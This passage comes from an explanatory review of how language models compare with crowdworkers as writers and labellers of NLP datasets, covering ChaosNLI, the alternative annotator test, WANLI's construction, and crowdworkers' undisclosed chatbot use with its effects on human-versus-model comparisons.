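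The combined result is more dependable. On the advanced page, two methods reached about 87% regardless of how they treated the excluded workers. Adding crowd labels helped because the workers' mistakes differed from GPT-4's. With these methods, the workers roughly matched or slightly beat GPT-4 at identifying findings, although GPT-4 was better on nearly everything else. On the basic page, no combination beat GPT-4 alone, so adding crowd labels can also make a model's labels worse.

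GPT-4 cost $122 for this work and the crowd cost $4,508, including qualification tasks. Paying 37 times as much for slightly less accurate labels makes little sense, but a builder who needs the extra four points might still pay for both. The experiment covered one task and a model from 2023. The crowd could add less to a newer model's labels, though He and colleagues' explanation suggests that this depends on whether the newer model's errors still differ from people's.

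### Disagreement about inference labels

Both comparisons involved sorting texts by topic or function. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is different, because it often depends on how much a reader is willing to assume. For many SNLI pairs, the official label received only three of the five votes.

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from the development sets of SNLI and MultiNLI. Only three of the five original annotators had agreed on the label for each pair. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, shows how people's answers are spread across the three labels.

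In one pair, the premise is that a person is gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. In another, the premise is that a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators had chosen entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral, since a person can wear headphones without listening to music.

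The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. Such changes are expected with only five votes. If 60% of people would choose entailment and 40% neutral, five random annotators have about a 32% chance of producing a neutral majority. The problem is less serious for the datasets as a whole, because most pairs are less divisive. The changed labels make up about 4% of SNLI's development set and 5% of MultiNLI's.

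Carelessness probably explains only a small part of the spread, because Nie and colleagues screened their annotators. They gave applicants an entry test of five easy pairs, which about 40% failed, then mixed more easy pairs into the work and blocked anyone who got too many wrong. A later dataset, VariErr, separates errors from genuine differences of interpretation. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) describes it as a set of 500 MultiNLI pairs in which a second round of annotation marks each label as one or the other. For some newer datasets, annotators also explain each label as they give it. According to *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), this makes it possible to study differences that the labels alone don't show.

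### How well models reproduce the spread

A model can choose the most popular label for every pair and still be a poor substitute for 100 people. For the parachute pair, a good substitute would split its labels equally between entailment and neutral. Nie and colleagues found that the models of 2020 could not reproduce how people's labels were distributed. The same models chose the majority label almost perfectly when people agreed but did little better than guessing when people were divided.

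In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with seven open models that write out their reasoning before answering. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each label before and after the reasoning, and compared it with the share of the 100 people who chose that label.

Jensen-Shannon divergence, the measure used, is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. If people split 50–50 and a model gives 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.10 or 0.15, depending on the base of the logarithm. Reasoning brought the models slightly closer to people, but a considerable gap remained. On the SNLI pairs, the models' average divergence was between 0.124 and 0.145 before reasoning and between 0.115 and 0.127 after. It also fell for most models on the MultiNLI pairs.

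With reasoning, all seven models chose the most popular label more often on the SNLI pairs, reaching 75% to 78% accuracy, but five of the seven chose it less often on the MultiNLI pairs. The pairs were selected to be divisive, so an individual person would often miss the majority label too.

The researchers then gave each model reasoning that another model had written. The reasoning mostly determined which label a model ranked first, while the shares of the other labels depended mainly on the model itself. On the MultiNLI pairs, the source of the reasoning accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in divergence. The model that read the reasoning accounted for 83% of the variation in divergence.

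Chen and colleagues' results come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the probabilities only approximate how often a model would give each answer if asked repeatedly. Larger models may do better, but on this evidence a dataset builder who wants to know how many people would accept an inference still has to ask people.

### The alternative annotator test

None of these comparisons gives a builder a rule for deciding whether a particular model is good enough for a particular task. Accuracy of 80% may be excellent for one codebook and poor for another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with each human annotator in turn and asking which of the two better matches the remaining annotators. The test has five steps:

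1. At least three people and the model label the same random sample of items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher calculates the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. The model wins the item if its share is at least as high as the person's. The person wins if the reverse is true, so both win a tie. The researcher then calculates each one's proportion of wins.
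4. A statistical test checks whether the model's proportion is greater than the person's minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the extra cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. If the model beats at least half of the people, it passes.

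The statistic in the fourth step is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where d is the person's proportion of wins minus the model's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across items, and n is the number of items. A large negative t favours the model.

As an invented example, suppose three crowdworkers and a model label 100 items, and the first worker is compared with the model. The model matches the other two workers better on 12 items, the first worker does so on 8, and they tie on 80. Ties count as wins for both, so the model wins 92% and the worker 88%, and d is −0.04. The standard deviation is about 0.45. After subtracting the allowance of 0.1 from d, t is −0.14/0.045, or about −3.1, which is significant, so the model beats this worker. Without the allowance, t would be about −0.9, which is not significant.

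The allowance also lets a model pass even if it is slightly worse than people. If the worker were better on 12 of the 100 items and the model on 8, t would be about −1.3 and the model would fail. With the same proportions and 300 items, t would be about −2.3, and the model would pass if the results were the same for all three workers. Passing therefore means only that the model is unlikely to be worse than the annotators by more than the allowance.

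Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models from 2024 on ten datasets, none of them about inference. Given only the instructions, at least one model passed on eight datasets, and GPT-4o passed on six. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on a ninth, which involved rating summaries. Within the dataset of skin lesion pictures, models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape.

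"The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge" recommends labelling 50 to 100 items, but that is probably too few for replacing crowdworkers. The test lets a model fall short of human annotators by a set allowance, which is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers. In the paper's own analysis, 50 to 100 items were usually enough with the allowance of 0.2, but models typically needed 100 to 150 to pass with the allowance of 0.1.

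The test also assumes that each person labels enough of the sample for a separate comparison. This is rarely true in crowdsourcing, where different workers usually label different items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to this case by checking whether agreement within a group of annotators falls by more than an acceptable amount when the model's labels are added. About 100 items are often enough for this check.

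Both tests use people as the standard, so neither can detect a mistake that the model and the annotators share. *AltRA-Test* also warns that passing means little when the annotators hardly agree. For example, in one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, annotators chose among 16 categories to name the relationship between two associated words, and pairs of people agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o passed, although it matched the majority label on just 38% of the items.

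Using a model to label NLI pairs can also hide disagreement among annotators. A model that always gave the annotators' majority label would get a perfect score in the original test and would be ideal for producing official labels like SNLI's. But it would give the parachute pair the same label every time, and its answers wouldn't show that half of the people had chosen a different one.

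## Datasets that mix model text and crowdworker text

Many datasets contain both model text and crowdworker text, sometimes because the builder planned it and sometimes because crowdworkers used a model without saying so. One planned mixture produced better training data for inference than crowdworkers had produced alone. Undisclosed use is harder to deal with because the builder often can't tell which text it affected.

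### How GPT-3 and crowdworkers wrote WANLI

For *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write inference pairs, then paid crowdworkers to label and correct them. They reasoned that people reliably write correct items but repeat themselves over thousands of them, while a model can copy a pattern from a few examples even if it doesn't understand the task. They started from MultiNLI, a crowdsourced dataset with 393,000 training pairs.

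To find hard examples, they first trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI in five passes and recorded its confidence in each pair's correct label after each pass. Confidence stays high throughout on easy pairs but swings up and down on others. They used the quarter of pairs with the largest swings as seeds. For each seed, they found the four pairs with the same label whose RoBERTa representations were most similar to the seed's. The pairs in each group tended to share a kind of reasoning rather than a topic.

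Liu and colleagues then gave each group of five pairs to Curie, the second-largest version of GPT-3, which wrote new pairs in the same pattern. They drew five outputs per seed. In one seed, the premise is that a part has a 5% chance of being free of defects, and the hypothesis is that it has a 95% chance of having a defect. For this seed, the model wrote the premise that 1% of the seats were vacant and the hypothesis that 99% were occupied.

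Next came automatic filters. The simple ones removed pairs in which GPT-3 had repeated the premise as the hypothesis (79,278 of them) or copied an example from the prompt. The main filter estimated how undecided RoBERTa would have been about a new pair:

estimated variability = the largest value, over the three labels, of the standard deviation of p(label) across the training passes

If the five saved versions of RoBERTa give "neutral" probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the standard deviation for that label is 0.23. If all five give 0.9, it is zero. Liu and colleagues kept the half of the pairs with the highest values, taking equal numbers from each intended label.

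Finally, two Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each pair without seeing the intended label. They could label it as written, revise it before labeling it, or discard it. Of 300 workers who took a qualification test, 69 passed, and the researchers sent them individual feedback throughout the work.

| Stage | Pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's output | 372,404 |
| Left after the simple filters | 287,241 |
| Left after the variability filter | 143,619 |
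| Reviewed by two crowdworkers each | 118,724 |
| Final dataset | 107,885 |

The workers' reviews removed about 9% of the pairs, and 3.5% of the final pairs contain a revision. One worker's vote was enough to discard a pair, but a revision counted only if both workers had made one, so individual workers made revisions at a higher rate than 3.5%. Liu and colleagues deliberately made revision difficult because workers who had more freedom in pilots often simplified the pairs and brought back artifacts already known from crowdsourced datasets.

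Generating text with GPT-3 cost $678. Workers earned 12 cents per review, which came to about $28,500, or 26 cents per finished pair, before platform fees and the cost of pilots. Their pay made up nearly all of the cost, even with GPT-3 generating text for them to review.

### Labels that changed under review

Only 15% of the final pairs are contradictions, although a third of the filtered pairs were meant to be. If a third of the reviewed pairs were also intended as contradictions, at most about 40% of those received that label. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 had difficulty writing contradictions because it was trained on mostly coherent text. When GPT-4 followed SNLI's instructions, contradiction was its most accurate label, so the weakness may be specific to GPT-3 or to the method of copying patterns.

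In a fully automatic dataset, most of those failed contradictions would have been mislabelled. Here they were still usable, because the workers labelled every example themselves. The strongest argument for this division of labour is probably that the model's text only has to be interesting and readable, and doesn't have to match an intended label.

When both workers left a pair unrevised, their chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.60. Two of the researchers labelled 80 of the disputed pairs and agreed on only 49%. One dispute was over whether a crime rate that fell by "almost half" had fallen by half. Since a third opinion seemed unlikely to settle such cases, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two labels at random. A model can therefore lose credit for a reasonable answer on the 5,000 test pairs.

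### Scores on other inference tests

Liu and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on MultiNLI and another on WANLI, then tested both models on eight datasets built independently of those two. The last row gives the models' scores on one part of MultiNLI's development set.

| Test set | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on WANLI |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| BIG-Bench NLI | 64.7% | 85.2% |
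| HANS | 78.1% | 89.3% |
| Winograd NLI | 56.1% | 67.3% |
| Adversarial NLI | 32.4% | 41.1% |
| NLI Diagnostics | 68.5% | 72.7% |
| NQ-NLI | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| FEVER NLI | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| MultiNLI | 90.3% | 80.2% |

Training on WANLI gave better results than training on MultiNLI on all eight test sets, with about a quarter as much data. On seven of them, WANLI alone also gave better results than the two datasets mixed. Some of the scores are still low. The 41% on Adversarial NLI, whose items people wrote to fool models, is not far above the third that guessing would give.

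The gains could have come from choosing hard examples rather than from GPT-3's writing. To check, the researchers trained RoBERTa on the most variable MultiNLI pairs, equal in number to the pairs in WANLI. RoBERTa still did better on every test set when trained on WANLI, so selecting from existing human pairs does not explain the gains. The researchers did not have crowdworkers write new pairs from the same groups of examples, which would have shown whether the writer needed to be a model. They also could not afford to rebuild the dataset with individual steps left out.

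WANLI has weaker artifacts than MultiNLI. With the labels balanced, a simple classifier that received only the hypotheses was right 41.6% of the time on WANLI and 49.6% on an equally large part of MultiNLI. Artifacts appear much stronger in unfiltered model text such as GPT-4's SNLI hypotheses, though they were measured with different classifiers. The words that predict labels in WANLI, such as "second" and "was", are mostly different from MultiNLI's and harder to explain. WANLI's premises also contain clues to the label, because each premise appears with only one hypothesis. A classifier that received only the premises was right 42.9% of the time.

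The places mentioned in WANLI are also less varied than those in MultiNLI. The United States accounts for 46% of them in WANLI and 26% in MultiNLI. Reviewers can't correct this imbalance by checking pairs one at a time.

### Later planned mixtures

In later projects, models still wrote items and people checked them. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) used InstructGPT to write 104,071 unlabelled inference pairs, then used a model trained on WANLI, the earlier mixed dataset, to pick out 16,826 that might have more than one reasonable label. In *ProMQA* (2024), models wrote questions and answers about practical activities, and people verified them. The verifiers approved most of the questions but added about 50% more answers. A model that reviews its own items is prone to miss a second correct answer, so having people add answers seems a good use of their time.

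Dataset builders can save more by having people check only a sample of the model's text. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) describes a dataset about particles with meanings such as "only" and "also". A model wrote variants of 1,041 base items, and three crowdworkers labelled two variants of each item. If the majority label matched the original label for both, the researchers kept all the item's variants. If it matched for one, they inspected all the variants by hand, and if it matched for neither, they discarded the item and its variants.

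This rule catches base items whose variants are mostly wrong, but it lets scattered errors through. If 80% of an item's variants are right, two random ones will both be right about 64% of the time, and the wrong 20% will then enter the dataset unnoticed. For labelling tasks, *CoAnnotating* (2023) proposes another way to limit human work, by sending people the items the model is uncertain about.

### Crowdsourcing pipelines rebuilt by students

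Some crowdsourced work is too complicated for one worker, so requesters split it into a pipeline of small jobs. In Find-Fix-Verify, for example, one group marks passages that need shortening, a second rewrites them and a third votes on the results. In *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (2023), Wu, Zhu and colleagues had students at Carnegie Mellon University rebuild seven such pipelines as a course assignment. Each student wrote prompts that gave every step to text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions.

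Classmates judged whether each version reproduced the original pipeline correctly. The students themselves used as few as three test cases to judge whether the version beat a single prompt for the whole task.

| Pipeline | Sample task | Versions | Correct | Better than one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map-Reduce | Write an essay in parts and merge them | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| HumorTool | Write satire | 4 | 3 | 1 |
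| Iterative Process | Brainstorm from earlier workers' ideas | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Microtasking | Sort a list | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Find-Fix-Verify | Shorten a text | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Price-Divide-Solve | Write an essay by repeatedly dividing it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task Paraphrase | Label the roles in a sentence through questions | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 19 versions, 16 were correct and ten beat the single prompt. None was compared with crowdworkers, so the table shows that a model can carry out the steps but gives little evidence of how well it does so compared with people. The observations about individual steps are more informative, although most come from one student each.

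The model was good at producing raw material. In the satire pipeline, it picked out the relevant features of a headline and listed associated ideas, but failed to turn them into jokes. It was also poor at leaving out weak or conflicting material, which a person merging paragraphs usually drops without being told to. When one step gave the university's mascot as a Scot and another as an owl, the merged essay included both. When asked to look for several kinds of writing fault at once, the model concentrated on spelling and missed wordiness.

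Wu and colleagues conclude that people balance competing requirements without explicit priorities, while a model needs to be told which matters most. They found that models respond well to requests that involve a comparison. Crowdworkers who see earlier ideas tend to stay close to them, and at first the model did too. One student fixed this by labelling the earlier ideas as low quality and telling the model to avoid their faults. Another asked for ideas that differed from the first set. Wu and colleagues think such requests would work less well on crowdworkers, but did not test this.

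This suggests a possible way to reduce the repeated mentions of swimming pools in GPT-4's SNLI hypotheses, since the brainstorming prompts included earlier outputs and GPT-4's prompts did not. A dataset builder could show the model its recent hypotheses and ask for something different, though a prompt can hold only a small part of a large dataset.

The students also had to replace constraints that a web page normally enforces. In Find-Fix-Verify, workers select a passage with the mouse, so it always matches the document. The model tended to return rewritten sentences that no longer fitted back into the text, until the prompt required exact copies. GPT-4 needed a similar check when it played the teacher in QuAC. Find-Fix-Verify ends with a vote, which would still have been useful with a model because the same prompt can give a different result each time. Two of the three students who rebuilt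 the method replaced or removed the vote, and one gave the mistaken reason that models don't have the variability of human workers.

### Undisclosed use on Mechanical Turk

Crowdworkers can also paste the instructions into a chatbot, so a requester may pay a person for text that a model wrote. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that workers had used a model to help write 33% to 46% of the summaries collected on Mechanical Turk around 1 June 2023. Forty-four workers supplied 46 distinct summaries, earning $1 for each medical abstract they condensed to about 100 words.

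General detectors were unreliable on this task. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that ChatGPT had written. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore trained their own detector on summaries of the same abstracts. They had 128 summaries written by people for an experiment published in 2019, and they generated another 320 by giving ChatGPT the workers' instructions. The detector was right 99% of the time on summaries held back from training.

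The two ends of the estimate come from two thresholds. The detector rated 21 of the 46 summaries more likely synthetic than not, and 15 of those at least 98% likely to be synthetic. With so few summaries, sampling error widens the range to between 20% and 61%.

The page also recorded typing and pasting, which the detector did not use. At the stricter threshold, the detector classified all five summaries typed without pasting as human. Pasting alone is weak evidence of model use, because many workers pasted phrases from the abstract. But of the 13 pasted summaries that shared less than 10% of their text with the abstract, the detector classified ten as synthetic. According to the logs, workers also often copied the task's instructions, which suggests that they used the instructions as a prompt.

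### Requests, hurdles and detection

A larger team that included the same three researchers continued this work in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, published in 2025. They estimated that about a third of 161 workers on Prolific used a model for the same kind of task. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to different combinations of requests and obstacles. They asked some workers directly not to use a model, and others indirectly, by asking them to summarise in their own words. They showed some workers the abstract as an image and prevented others from copying and pasting.

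Without any of these measures, estimated use was 27.6%. A direct request combined with the image reduced it to 15.9%. The indirect request had no significant effect. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 identified as users under strict criteria admitted it.

Prevention also had drawbacks. Disabling paste removes one of the best signs of model use, so the remaining cases are harder to find. Workers directly asked not to use a model kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords. The synthetic summaries were much more alike than the human ones, but they kept more keywords (40% versus 31%), so a requester who filters for quality could end up keeping synthetic summaries and discarding human ones.

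Crowdworkers' use of models varies widely by platform and task. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025. Signs of model use appeared for under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, although all participants had approval rates above 98%. When they asked another 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no use. The drop, from at most four people to none, could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data.

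Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model, so these figures are also estimates. A short opinion survey gives workers less reason to use a model than a dense medical abstract does, so the low rate on Prolific doesn't show that workers there had stopped using models since 2023. Writing questions about a passage is more like summarizing an abstract than answering a survey, so the higher estimate probably applies better to reading datasets.

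None of their participants used an agent that operates the browser by itself. Xu and Malkin tried such agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity on their survey and found that the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer. Requesters can't count on this, but it is a good reason to include a direct question about AI use.

### A survey of 155 researchers

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed model use in their data. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience. The true share of researchers affected may be higher, because some had not looked for model use and others could have missed it. It could also be lower among researchers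 outside the sample, because people who had met the problem had more reason to respond.

The 44 relied mainly on their impressions of the writing and on suspiciously fast work; 28 mentioned each. Only five used detection software. Nearly all had expected the problem, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. Ten had taken none, and five of them did not know what to do.

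There was no standard response to suspicious answers. Twenty-five of the 44 excluded them, 12 kept them with a label, and six kept them without any special treatment (some did more than one of these). Seventeen rejected the work, and 13 took no action against the worker. Rejecting work for its style is risky because a person can write a fluent, generic answer and would then lose pay and have their approval rating lowered.

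The survey's open answers give some idea of whether researchers still trust crowdsourcing, which it did not ask directly. Of 127 who described the effects on research, 29 mentioned the validity of results and 24 said that answers were becoming more alike. Two said that crowdsourced data had been poor anyway. Asked when it was acceptable for workers to use a model, 14 of 120 said never and about half named a limited purpose, such as correcting grammar. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in the survey. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that crowdsourcing can survive only if researchers stop treating it as a quick way to collect or check data.

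### Comparisons between human and model data

Undisclosed use makes the "human" side of a comparison partly a model's work. If a share m of the human items really came from a model like the one being tested, any difference in averages shrinks:

measured gap = (1 − m) × true gap

Suppose that models correctly answer 60% of questions written by people and 80% of questions written by a model. If a third of the supposedly human questions came from a similar model, the score on the human set rises to about 67%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 13. This calculation assumes that workers submit the model's text unchanged, and a different model could shift the result in other ways. But mixing usually makes people and models look more alike, so a finding of no difference is the least trustworthy. The human set also becomes less varied, because hundreds of workers who consult the same chatbot no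 longer write in hundreds of different ways.

When workers copy labels from a model, they inflate its measured agreement with people. If a model agrees with people on 70% of items, and workers copy its answers on 30% of items, the measured agreement is 79%. The model can then pass a test that uses human annotators as the standard because some of the labels are its own. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses the harder case in which nobody knows the right answers.

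Datasets collected before late 2022 largely avoid the problem of crowdworkers submitting model text as their own. Few crowdworkers had easy access to a model that could do their job before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Crowdworkers had finished SNLI, SQuAD, NewsQA, QuAC, DROP and CondaQA by then, so the items labelled human in comparisons that use these datasets were almost certainly written by people. Veselovsky and colleagues also relied on data from before ChatGPT, because they needed summaries known to be human-written to train their detector.

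More recent human checks are less certain because the crowdworkers may have used models themselves. Gill and colleagues used answers from Prolific workers to decide which of GPT-4 Turbo's items to keep. If some of those workers had consulted a model, the selection would favour items with answers that models give, and the generated test would look easier than it was. There is no evidence that this happened. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the models agreed with the coders more than the crowdworkers did, so any crowdworkers who used a model probably raised the crowd's measured agreement.

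Older datasets are less likely to contain model text, but they still have their artifacts, and models may have trained on them. Dataset builders who need new text written by people may have to hire and supervise a small group directly, as Putri and colleagues did in Indonesia and as one of the surveyed researchers prefers to do.
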